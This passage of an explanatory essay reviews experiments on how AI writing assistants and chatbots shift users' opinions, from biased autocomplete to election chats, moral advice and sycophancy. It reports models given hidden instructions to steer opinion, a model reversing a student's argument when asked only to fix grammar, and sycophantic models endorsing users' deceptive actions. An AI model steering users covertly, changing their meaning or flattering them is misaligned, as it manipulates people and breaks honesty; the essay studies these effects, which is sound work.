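The main result depends less on memory, since random assignment should make the groups similar at the start, though only on average. If the groups really had differed by 0.14 standard deviations beforehand, most of the difference in the survey (about 0.2) would have existed before anyone started writing. With around 500 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so faulty memory is the better explanation. Still, measuring opinions in advance would have been much better, because without that nobody can tell how far any individual moved, or whether the assistant changed existing opinions or mostly supplied one to people who had none.

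The experiment also covered a single topic, which the researchers chose partly because most people don't have entrenched views on it.

### New topics, and opinions recorded in advance

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published two more experiments in Science Advances, with 2,582 participants in total. One topic was the death penalty, and the suggestion about the Eighth Amendment comes from this study. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

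In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group wrote without suggestions after reading a fixed list of the model's arguments. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to disguise the one about testing.

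People who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. This could mean that half of them moved one step, for example from "not sure" to leaning in favour. If the standard deviation of answers was around 1.2 points, which is a guess but would be ordinary for such a question, the effect size would be about 0.4, roughly twice the effect on opinions in the social media experiment.

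The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. This helps answer the objection that the assistant in the 2023 experiment may just have told people things they didn't know, since the list should then have worked about as well. However, people can skim a list and forget much of it before they start writing, whereas a suggestion appears mid-sentence, on the very point the writer is trying to make. Good tutors time their remarks in the same way, and we don't call that manipulation. The comparison therefore shows that the way arguments reach people matters, but not that people moved for reasons they would reject.

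About 30 per cent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and the shift appeared among them too. So the effect can't come only from people defending text the model wrote for them.

The size of the effect in this group is uncertain because people who accepted no suggestions may differ from everyone else. The researchers randomly assigned who had the assistant, but people chose whether to accept its suggestions. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the group that accepted none would contain a larger share of opponents of testing than the control group, which should have made any shift toward testing look smaller. Other differences could make the shift look larger. For instance, confident writers might be more likely both to ignore suggestions and to like tests.

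In the second experiment, the researchers addressed the problem of memory by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or conservative side depending on the topic. People who wrote with it moved from their earlier positions toward its side, while people who wrote alone did not. Because the researchers had recorded everyone's earlier opinions, a chance difference between the groups can no longer explain the result. Nor can the result be explained by a topic on which people are unusually easy to sway, because Americans have argued about the death penalty for decades.

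### The warnings

Because most people hadn't noticed the bias in the first experiment, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues expected pointing it out to help. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and debriefed others right after it. Dolan reports that neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift. This surprised the team, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

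Accounts of the warning differ. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that the team told people the AI was biased. Science News compares the warning to the notice under ChatGPT's text box, which says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. A warning about bias tells writers what to look for, while a notice like ChatGPT's is so general and familiar that it would not be very surprising if it failed.

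Whether a study detects an effect also depends on how many people take part. Suppose the researchers divided the 1,097 participants evenly into four groups (no assistant, assistant only, warning and debriefing), with about 275 in each. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of one point, the estimated difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. The study could then easily miss the effect of a warning that removed a quarter of a half-point shift, but not one that removed most of it. So it is reasonable to conclude that warnings of this kind don't solve the problem, but not that they have no effect.

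Participants learned in the debriefing that the tool had been biased, when they could still remember what they had written, but they didn't adjust their answers. Most firmly denied that the assistant had influenced them, so perhaps they saw no reason to revise their opinions. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside each suggestion while people write.

### Doubts that remain

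Neither experiment measured opinions weeks after the writing task, though the second had recorded them weeks before it. Jakesch and colleagues called the shift in their study "likely transient" but did not measure how long it lasted. Naaman pointed out to Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an American election. But the shift would have to last until polling day, despite everything else voters read and hear, and change votes as well as survey answers. An experiment with one session can't show whether people who use an assistant every day would drift further over time or get used to its suggestions and stop reading them.

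Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. There is decent evidence against the simplest form of this. In 2023, only about 14 per cent of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's influence on opinions, and in 2026 the unrelated questions made the purpose harder to guess. Participants trying to please the researchers would probably also have reacted to hearing that the assistant was biased.

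Someone who has just written five sentences in favour of standardised tests may choose the matching survey answer to avoid looking inconsistent, whatever she thinks. This subtler effect is harder to rule out, but asking her again a month later, in a survey with no visible connection to the essay, would help. It would also help show how long any change in opinion lasts.

The 2026 paper shares four of its six authors with the 2023 one, so it isn't an independent replication. Other groups provide some support. Dhillon and colleagues, cited by Baumler and Daumé, found that suggestions, especially paragraph-long ones, can influence writers' opinions.

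Baumler and Daumé's own experiment, presented in 2026, had mixed results. They had 414 people write short stories, some of them with a tool that offered up to three possible next words, as a phone keyboard does. For each story, the suggestions either followed stereotypes about gender and sexuality or went against them, for example by referring to a doctor or a president as "she". In some scenarios, suggestions that went against the stereotype led to significantly more stories that did the same. But people overrode these suggestions much more often than they overrode stereotypical ones. Even when every suggestion went against the stereotype, no more than half of the clearly gendered stories in any scenario did so. For personality traits, such as whether men or women are trustworthy, the effects were weaker and less clear.

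Baumler and Daumé measured what people wrote, not their attitudes, and a single word gives a writer much less to react to than a 24-word argument. Their result still suggests that what writers already expect to say can weaken a suggestion's influence. They also warn that experiments with longer suggestions may overestimate the influence, because paid participants have less reason than ordinary users to check that the text they accept matches what they mean. Someone posting about the death penalty under her own name, where her family can read it, would presumably be more careful.

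Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues also chose which side the assistant took, so their experiments can't test the model's own values.

### Assistants that nobody told to take a side

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports a set of studies of ordinary assistants by Paul Röttger and three colleagues, with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers who rated their paragraphs. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave an opinion on three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for everyone eligible. The propositions came from a pool of 100, with equal numbers from the left and the right. Writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

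Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph for the same person, based on either the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph. Writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion. Other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, read both versions and rated them on 29 questions about the opinion, the writing and the writer. The table shows how some of the average ratings changed with AI assistance, on scales from 0 to 100.

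| How the writer or text seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

The opinions that readers perceived shifted toward the extremes. For example, a writer whose own paragraph put her at 70 out of 100 in favour of a proposition might seem to be at about 74 with AI, and one at 30 might seem to be at about 26. The paper's main findings don't include a shift to the left or right. All three models produced the same general pattern, and their average distortion was almost identical. The distortion was about twice as large when the model worked from a rating or bullet points as when it revised a full paragraph.

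Writers could correct this, but they edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. But AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate when compared with what the writers had said about themselves, which suggests that the AI wasn't just expressing convictions that people had undersold in their own paragraphs. Writers also disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, and rated how okay they would be with it at an average of 35 out of 100.

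These findings concern how readers see writers, not what writers believe. A writer who approves a paragraph firmer than her own opinion may adopt the firmer opinion, or she may just think the paragraph reads well. To find out, researchers would have to measure writers' views before and after they use the assistant and compare them with the views of people who wrote alone, as Williams-Ceci and her colleagues did with their one-sided assistant.

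Warnings failed here as well. In a second study, with 669 writers, some had to click through a warning, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They were about as likely to edit the AI's paragraphs, and to prefer them, as writers who saw no warning.

A third study tried to change the output instead. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no reliable effect. But exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the model generated several paragraphs and two other models, trained on readers' ratings, picked the one closest to how extreme the writer's own text would seem. The exaggeration was larger here than in the main study because the models worked only from bullet points. The selection method also made the text seem less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI's version in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59. Readers tend to see more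 extreme text as more confident, so it's difficult to remove the extremity and keep the confidence.

The exaggeration may also affect readers. In one study, 7,996 people rated their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph about them. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers toward the paragraph's side by 1.4 points more than the same writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, and it was not significant where the AI had changed them least. In another study, readers who could send part of a 20p stake to a paragraph's writer sent about 1.6p more to writers who had used AI.

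The researchers conclude that distortion makes the AI's text more persuasive. Another explanation is that the AI helped poor writers the most. In their data, distortion was larger when the writer's own paragraph was weaker, so the high-distortion comparisons probably compare the AI's text with the least convincing human paragraphs. Under either explanation, the text persuaded readers toward the position the writer had chosen. An assistant like this strengthens each user's side of the argument rather than moving people toward the model's own values.

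Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a shift toward neutrality instead. They had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 45 without AI and 55 with the option to use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it generate much of their text, and their essays were 69 per cent more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without AI. These participants felt their essays were less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

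This is weaker evidence than a fully randomised comparison, because people chose how much to use the AI. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. The researchers also relied on another model, GPT-4o, to judge which side each essay took.

The two findings may be compatible. In the British study, the model always received the writer's opinion in some form and argued for it more firmly than she had. In the study on money, people could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, and the model may then have presented several perspectives, as its developers often train it to do. If that is right, how much a person tells the assistant about her view will affect whether the text is firmer or blander than that view.

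Abdulhai and colleagues also found signs that models shift essays in a particular direction. They gave three models 86 essays that university students had written in 2021 for or against self-driving cars, along with expert feedback on each, and had the models revise them. They compared these revisions with the students' own second drafts using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models' were larger and went in much the same direction for every essay. The researchers interpret that direction as a shift toward support for self-driving cars.

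One student concluded that America is perhaps not ready for these cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. That reverses the student's reason, and a tired writer could miss the change.

This result comes closer than the others to showing that models' default leanings enter people's text. But embeddings capture style as well as content, so the common direction may partly come from the models' similar writing styles. The claim that the essays became more favourable to self-driving cars rests on the researchers' reading of examples. A count of how many essays changed sides would be more convincing.

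They also looked at peer review, where people have more at stake than in a paid experiment. A detection tool classified 21 per cent of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as written by AI, even though the conference forbids this and senior researchers can see the reviewers' names. The reviews it flagged gave scores a point higher on average. This doesn't show that the AI changed anyone's mind, since a reviewer who has AI write the whole review may never have formed an opinion of the paper, but the conference still treats the score as the reviewer's own.

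## How co-writing changes what a writer thinks

Someone who has an AI write a whole text may never think about the question, while a person who writes with inline suggestions usually does, and writes most of the text herself. Yet in experiments with one-sided assistants, her opinion tends to shift too. To find out how this happens, Advait Bhat, Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, Mor Naaman and Maurice Jakesch had writers watch replays of their own sessions, and they describe the results in *Reactive Writers*.

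Nineteen adults from the United States and Britain wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant whose suggestions either favoured or criticised social media. Immediately afterwards, each joined a video call of 30 to 45 minutes, in which an interviewer replayed the session, showing the text, the cursor and every suggestion, and paused it to ask what the writer had been thinking. The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, including 462 in which people wrote without an assistant.

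### One suggestion, step by step

In the standard psychological account, writing starts with a search of memory, and the people interviewed started that way. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another thought of friends a spouse had lost in political arguments. When they paused to work out a sentence, a suggestion appeared within a second or two.

In the first stage, the AI's suggestions capture the writer's attention. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," said one participant, a trained writer. "I'm reading the sentence." The participant began typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

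In the logs, people with an assistant took on average about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that people writing alone would have seen suggestions for 72 seconds, given how long they paused, and they attribute the difference of about 40 seconds to evaluating the suggestions. But people may have spent some of that time waiting for the letters to appear and pressing the tab key.

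Next, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, mainly by asking whether she agrees with it. The researchers call this agreement-governed inclusion. Her question has changed from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this?", which is much easier to answer and an easy test for a suggestion to pass. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Suggestions about harassment and fake news pass because these are real problems, but many suggestions about the benefits would have passed too if the assistant had offered them.

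Good prose made participants even more willing to accept suggestions. One thought the suggestions sounded like they came from somebody who had researched the subject, and after about four sentences began accepting them without reading to the end. But three of the 19 participants found the assistant constantly intrusive, including one who noticed how positive its suggestions were and decided not to trust them.

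In the last stage, personalisation, the writer adapts the text to her own voice and experience. One participant accepted the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society", deleted "overall" because the benefits might not outweigh the harms, and then added personal experiences to explain the claim. The edited sentence matched the participant's view more closely, but the rest of the passage still developed the assistant's point.

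Rejected suggestions could also influence the writing. Two participants who disagreed with a suggestion wanted to argue against it, so they wrote about the assistant's topic but took the opposite side.

### How far the assistant's topics spread

To see whether this happens on a larger scale, the researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as privacy and mental health. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text in the posts people wrote with it.

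The odds that a topic appeared in a post rose by a factor of 3.97 when the writer saw at least one suggestion on it. If 20 per cent of writers would mention hate speech without seeing a suggestion about it, about 50 per cent would mention it after seeing at least one. When the researchers counted only text that people had typed themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which in this example would be an increase from 20 to 29 per cent. Each additional suggestion on a topic was also associated with about 4.4 more words on it, roughly two of which the writer had typed.

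These figures are correlations, and the true effect of the suggestions is probably smaller. The model continues whatever the writer has just typed, so a person who brings up bullying will tend to see suggestions about bullying. The researchers pooled the topics over each whole session, so their analysis can't distinguish this case from one where the suggestion came first. The calculation of the odds also doesn't adjust for a topic's popularity. If many people would write about mental health anyway, and the model often suggests it, the two will often occur together even if nobody reads the suggestions. The logs record when everything happened, so a later analysis could count only topics that the writer hadn't yet mentioned when the suggestion appeared.

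Comparing the groups gives better evidence of cause and effect, because participants were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one devoted more to making connections around the world. But this text includes suggestions they accepted from the model. The researchers also discarded incomplete or unusual sessions, about 17 per cent of those with an assistant and 9 per cent of those without, so the remaining groups may differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the suggestions.

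### Why the writers felt in control

One participant could see in the replay that the post had moved away from an originally neutral position and was fine with that, saying, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another said they hadn't been influenced, because they had rejected some of the suggestions.

They were right that they could reject or change anything on the screen, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them. Suppose the woman writing about the death penalty sees suggestions about wrongful convictions, the cost of appeals and racial bias in sentencing. She agrees with all of them and puts them in her own words. If no suggestion mentions deterrence or the victims' families, her post may be more one-sided than if she had written it alone, even though she approved every sentence. Checking each suggestion carefully wouldn't have shown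 her which arguments were missing.

Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, a theory about the news media. The political scientist Bernard Cohen observed that the press may not succeed in telling people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. An assistant can similarly steer a writer toward certain topics while she is deciding what to say next. Newspaper readers can find the stories one paper left out by reading another, but a writer would have to stop and think of the missing topics herself, and the suggestions interrupt that thinking.

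People also edit AI-written text less than one might expect. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that British writers who could edit an AI's paragraphs rarely did, and that when they did, the typical edit left the text about 96 per cent the same. The writers did care about the issues, rating their importance at a median of 65 out of 100.

The assistant in *Reactive Writers* was instructed to take one side, so its choice of topics was unusually lopsided, and it offered suggestions at almost every pause. The researchers expect that a more neutral assistant would also capture writers' attention, but say that their strongest conclusions apply to opinionated ones. Any assistant has to suggest some topics before others. If its choices varied from one session to the next, they would push different writers in different directions and might have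 no overall effect on opinion. The study can't show whether a default model's choices are consistent enough to have one.

### Explanations for the change of opinion

People can write more about addiction without coming to believe that social media is harmful. Naaman described the shift in opinion to Science News as "the subtlest of manipulations". Whether that fits depends on why people change their minds, since it would be a strange way to describe simply learning something new. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the 2026 experiments weren't designed to identify the cause, but she and Jakesch and colleagues between them suggest five possible causes.

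If new information causes the shift in opinion, the shift should grow as people read more arguments and be small among people who already know them. In the 2023 experiment, posts written with an assistant differed from the control group's about as much in the first sentence as in later ones. Jakesch and colleagues count this against the information explanation, because people who write with other people tend to change their views gradually.

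But that result is about the posts, and the first sentence may contain words the writer accepted from the model, so it can favour one side before she has changed her mind. One good argument can also change a person's mind straight away. The weaker effect of the fixed list of arguments in 2026 is better evidence, though people may have skimmed the list. Judging by the interviews, the suggestions mostly seem to have reminded people of things they already knew. One participant wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without help, but had presumably heard of both.

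Social conformity means adopting a view to meet other people's expectations or win their acceptance. If it explains the shift in opinion, the shift should be larger when the assistant seems like a person, and users should feel some pressure to go along with it. Jakesch and colleagues presented their assistant as a tool, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt such pressure. The researchers see some support for conformity because most participants considered the assistant knowledgeable. However, trusting a source because it is probably right isn't the same as wanting its approval, and fits the information explanation better. Of the five explanations, conformity has the least evidence.

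According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, people without a firm opinion partly infer what they think from what they do. Someone who has just written five sentences about the harms of social media may conclude that they must be worried about them. If this explains why co-writing shifts opinions, the shift should be largest among people with weak opinions, and it should depend on what they wrote. In the 2023 study, the shift was indeed strong among people who often accepted suggestions. But people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text, so frequent acceptance may be a result of agreement rather than a cause.

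In the first 2026 experiment, some people accepted none of the assistant's suggestions and still moved toward its side. This doesn't quite rule out self-perception, because a person can refuse every suggested word and still write a different post from the one she had in mind. The topics in people's self-typed text suggest that this happens. A shift among people whose posts hadn't changed at all would be stronger evidence against self-perception.

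Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two inconsistent thoughts, such as "I oppose this" and "I have just argued for it". People can relieve it by changing their opinion. The theory predicts the largest shifts among people who wrote something they disagreed with, especially if they felt free to refuse, because they can't blame someone else's instructions. Co-writing may seem to fit the theory well because the writers felt so free.

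In the best-known test of this prediction, researchers ask people to write an essay for a position they oppose, and remind only some of them that taking part is voluntary. A 1983 experiment of this kind, with ten people per group, found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) reports a study based on that experiment, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Reminding people that they had a choice made no significant difference to their opinions. But people who argued against their own view ended up less opposed to the position than those who wrote about something neutral.

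Among the researchers, Willem Sleegers said that the effect of writing the essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis, while David Vaidis stressed that the effect of choice had failed to replicate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Critics objected that people in the "low choice" group still felt moderately free on average, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that the "low choice" groups in nine earlier studies felt even freer, yet researchers still interpreted those results as support for the theory. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove the theory.

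The more useful finding for co-writing is that arguing for a side in an essay can shift a person's opinion without any AI. Dissonance is one possible explanation, and self-perception is another. Dissonance fits less well here because writers mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with, or at least didn't object to, which leaves little inconsistency to feel bad about. The participant who noticed having drifted from a neutral position wasn't bothered by it.

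The remaining candidate explanation is biased scanning, in which reasons for one side come to mind more easily because a person has just been thinking about them. Nobody can review everything they know about social media before answering a survey question. After a few minutes with the critical assistant, addiction and bullying may come to mind most easily. One participant described a similar effect, saying that the suggestions made the harms seem greater and that "I started thinking less about the pros".

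Biased scanning requires people to consider the suggestions but not to accept them, which fits the opinion shift among those who accepted none. It could also explain why warnings failed, because hearing that a tool is biased doesn't bring the missing reasons to mind. Biased scanning probably fits the present evidence best, but that evidence has barely tested it. It predicts that the shift will fade as other reasons come back to mind, but neither experiment measured opinions again later. It also suggests that writers who argued back should shift less than others, or even away from the assistant's side.

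### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by controlling which reasons people see and what they do with them. *Borrowed or kept*, a study of how AI affects reasoning, shows how to limit such a comparison to one difference. Two groups used the same model with the same hidden instructions, and only the interface differed. One group couldn't open the AI panel until they had submitted their own position and an outline of three to five points.

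Weeks before the writing task, participants in an experiment on opinions could give their view on the death penalty, say how firmly they hold it and list every reason they can think of on both sides. Researchers would then randomly assign them to write alone or to one of four other groups that see arguments for one side. For some of these groups, the arguments would use only familiar reasons, meaning those the person had already listed. The table shows which groups should shift more toward that side than people who write alone, if a single explanation accounts for the whole effect.

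| What people do | New information | Self-perception or dissonance | Biased scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write with suggestions that give unfamiliar reasons | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| Write with suggestions that give familiar reasons | No shift | Shift | Shift |
| Read familiar reasons and rate their grammar, without writing a post | No shift | No shift | Shift |
| Write with familiar reasons, then reread their own full list | No shift | Shift | Little or no shift |

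The earlier answers would help distinguish self-perception from dissonance. Self-perception predicts the largest shift among people who started with weak opinions, while dissonance predicts it among firm opponents who used the suggestions anyway. To test conformity, the researchers could show half the writers the suggestions as ordinary autocomplete and the other half the same suggestions from a named assistant that greets and chats with them. If conformity matters, the second group should shift more.

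If each of the five groups had 400 people and opinion changes had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 0.14 points. That is small enough to distinguish a half-point shift from none, with fewer people in total than the 2026 experiments had. The study would be less able to show how much each of several causes contributed to a shift, and more than one may well contribute.

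## Conversation, moral advice and the pull in both directions

Once a person in a conversation has said what she thinks, the model's replies may drift toward her view, which is the opposite of steering. Experiments on conversation therefore have to account for influence in both directions.

### Voters who talked about Biden and Trump

For *Hidden Persuaders*, Yujin Potter and four colleagues had 695 registered voters discuss the 2024 election with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. They ran the experiment in 2024, while Joe Biden was the presumptive Democratic nominee. The researchers instructed the models only to discuss the candidates' policies. Each voter divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after the conversation, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4.

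| Voters at the start | Points for Biden before | Points for Biden after |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Biden supporters | 93.1 | 93.1 |

Some of the movement among Trump supporters could be noise, since people who start near zero can hardly go lower. But noise should also have lowered the Biden supporters' average from 93, and that average didn't change. Noise also can't easily explain why neutral voters moved mostly toward Biden.

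A control group of another 240 voters wrote down their thoughts about the candidates without talking to a model. Compared with this group, and after adjusting for starting views, talking with Claude added 1.7 points for Biden, talking with Llama added 1.5 and talking with GPT-4 added 2.3. The paper describes the control group as additional data, so voters may not have been randomly assigned to talk or write, though the groups had similar demographics and starting views.

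In the paper, Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The increase looks much larger than a shift of one or two points because the calculation counts everyone above 50 as a Biden voter, so a neutral voter who moved from 50 to 51 counted in full. Twenty-four per cent of neutral voters moved to Biden's side.

Potter and colleagues leave open whether the models' leaning caused the shift. The models' replies favoured Biden whichever candidate the voter supported, according to ratings by Claude 3, whose ratings of the voters' own messages closely matched their stated support. Llama's replies favoured him most and GPT-4's least, yet GPT-4 had the largest effect and Llama the smallest. The differences in effect are well within the margin of error, so they don't show that a subtler leaning works better, but they also don't follow the pattern one would expect if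 the leaning alone caused the shift. Voters may have shifted because they learned something about the candidates' records, or simply because they enjoyed a civil conversation about politics.

### A larger experiment with no detectable effect

Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment with US voters separates these possibilities better. Each of 1,523 Americans considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, they were randomly assigned either to give their opinion straight away or to have three minutes to talk with a randomly chosen model first.

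The researchers had already measured where 43 models stood on each topic. They picked models from the liberal and conservative ends, and told some to argue for their side and others only to stay on the topic and behave naturally. Conversations with the models told to behave naturally moved people 0.2 percentage points away from the model's measured position.

The "conservative" models were arguably often just less liberal than the rest, since all the models came out on the Democratic side on a general survey of policy questions. Comparing the two sets would miss any push to the left that all the models shared equally. But the researchers also compared people who had talked to each set with people who had talked to a deliberately balanced model or to none, and found no difference there either.

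A better explanation is that the leaning in the models' survey answers apparently didn't carry over into three minutes of chat, and people can't move toward a leaning that isn't in the conversation. A check of the conversations found that those with instructed models ended on the side the model was supposed to favour 60 per cent of the time. Natural conversations did so 50 per cent of the time, about what one would expect by chance. This fits another of the paper's results. The researchers put hundreds of political questions from real ChatGPT users to several models, and a panel of judging models classified between 64 and 81 per cent of each model's replies as neutral. The experiment is therefore better evidence that default models rarely take a side than that people resist models that do.

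The two studies' results also conflict less than they seem to. The upper limit of Aldahoul and colleagues' uncertainty range is an odds ratio of 1.17, or a shift of roughly 1.4 percentage points, judging by how their other odds ratios convert. The estimates in *Hidden Persuaders* were 1.5 to 2.3 points, on a different kind of scale and with margins of error of about 1.4. An effect of around one point would be compatible with both.

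One point is small for a single conversation, but not negligible in politics. Aldahoul and colleagues cite earlier research that found the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved people's vote choice by 0.8 points, measured immediately afterwards. Neither experiment tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

### When the model has a side

Experiments with opinionated models get much clearer results. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, using hidden instructions to produce the bias.

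In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), before and after asking the model about them. Democrats who talked with the conservative version became more favourable to the conservative topics than Democrats who talked with the neutral version. Republicans who talked with the liberal version became less favourable to them.

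In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They submitted a budget to the model, discussed its feedback and then revised the budget. Democrats who used the conservative model took an average of 5.7 percentage points from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave more to veterans and public safety. Republicans who used the liberal model added 5.0 points to education and took 6.6 from public safety.

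These changes are large, but the task made them more likely. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, and their decisions didn't affect a real city. Someone who feels strongly about school funding may still accept a suggested compromise in a game.

The models didn't differ detectably in their persuasion techniques, such as repetition or appeals to authority, but they raised different considerations. The conservative model's responses focused more on security and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal model's focused more on fairness and the economy. Suggestions in co-writing have a similar effect on a writer's choice of topics.

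Slightly more than half of the people with a biased model recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that recognising it protected them. The comparison is weak, because the participants judged the bias after the conversation and there were only about 200 of them in the biased groups. But the result is consistent with the writing experiments, in which warnings failed.

The study's most relevant result for default models came from the neutral version, which moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on the two topics that liberals usually support, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife protection law). The liberal version had no further effect. Fisher and colleagues hadn't expected this, and the cause isn't fully clear because every participant talked with some version of the model. Most participants began by asking what the topic was, and someone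 who learns that an unfamiliar law protects wildlife may support it even if the explanation has no slant. A comparison group that read an encyclopedia entry instead would help show whether the model's slant or the information itself changed people's views.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

Political questions involve parties and familiar arguments, which may make people cautious. *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used the trolley problem instead. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

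The researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then gave 767 Americans one of these answers to read, followed by one of two versions of the dilemma. People tended to agree with the advice they had read. In the bridge version, whether most people approved of the sacrifice depended on which answer they had read. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT rather than a human moral adviser didn't remove the effect.

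About 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. At least some of them were mistaken, because the judgements people said they would have made on their own tended to match the advice they had happened to read. The 80 per cent figure alone wouldn't show this, since they could all have been right if the advice had changed only the other 20 per cent's minds. People made a similar mistake when they misremembered their earlier opinions of social media after using a one-sided writing assistant.

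ChatGPT influenced users' verdicts in this experiment even though it had no settled position on the question. Across many users, the effects would therefore partly cancel out, and a survey of the population might show no change. This might reassure someone concerned about steering toward a model's own values. It gives little reassurance to the person making the decision, whose verdict still depended partly on which answer ChatGPT happened to generate that day.

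*ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments With or Without Justification* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people followed bare advice about as readily as advice with reasons, and that this also held when the advice was attributed to a human. The researchers suggest that any advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, good arguments do little to explain the effect, at least in this setting. But trolley problems are hypothetical and have no comfortable answer, and participants only read a short text. A man deciding whether to move his mother into a care home knows far more about his situation than any adviser does, and will have to live with the result.

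In *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-being*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Three quarters of them later reported following its advice. These are self-reports, and the advice may often have matched what people already intended to do. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that people defer to a chatbot only when nothing is at stake.

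### The pull toward the user

Sycophancy changes how a conversation can affect someone's views. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on descriptions of people's actions. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, including in cases that involved deception or manipulation.

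The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies more highly and trusted it more.

The conversation could affect people in this experiment without moving them toward the model's view. For example, a woman who is 60 per cent sure that her sister owes her an apology might come away 80 per cent sure, and she would probably describe the model as fair. If she had heard her sister's account and thought it over, she might have decided that they owed each other an apology.

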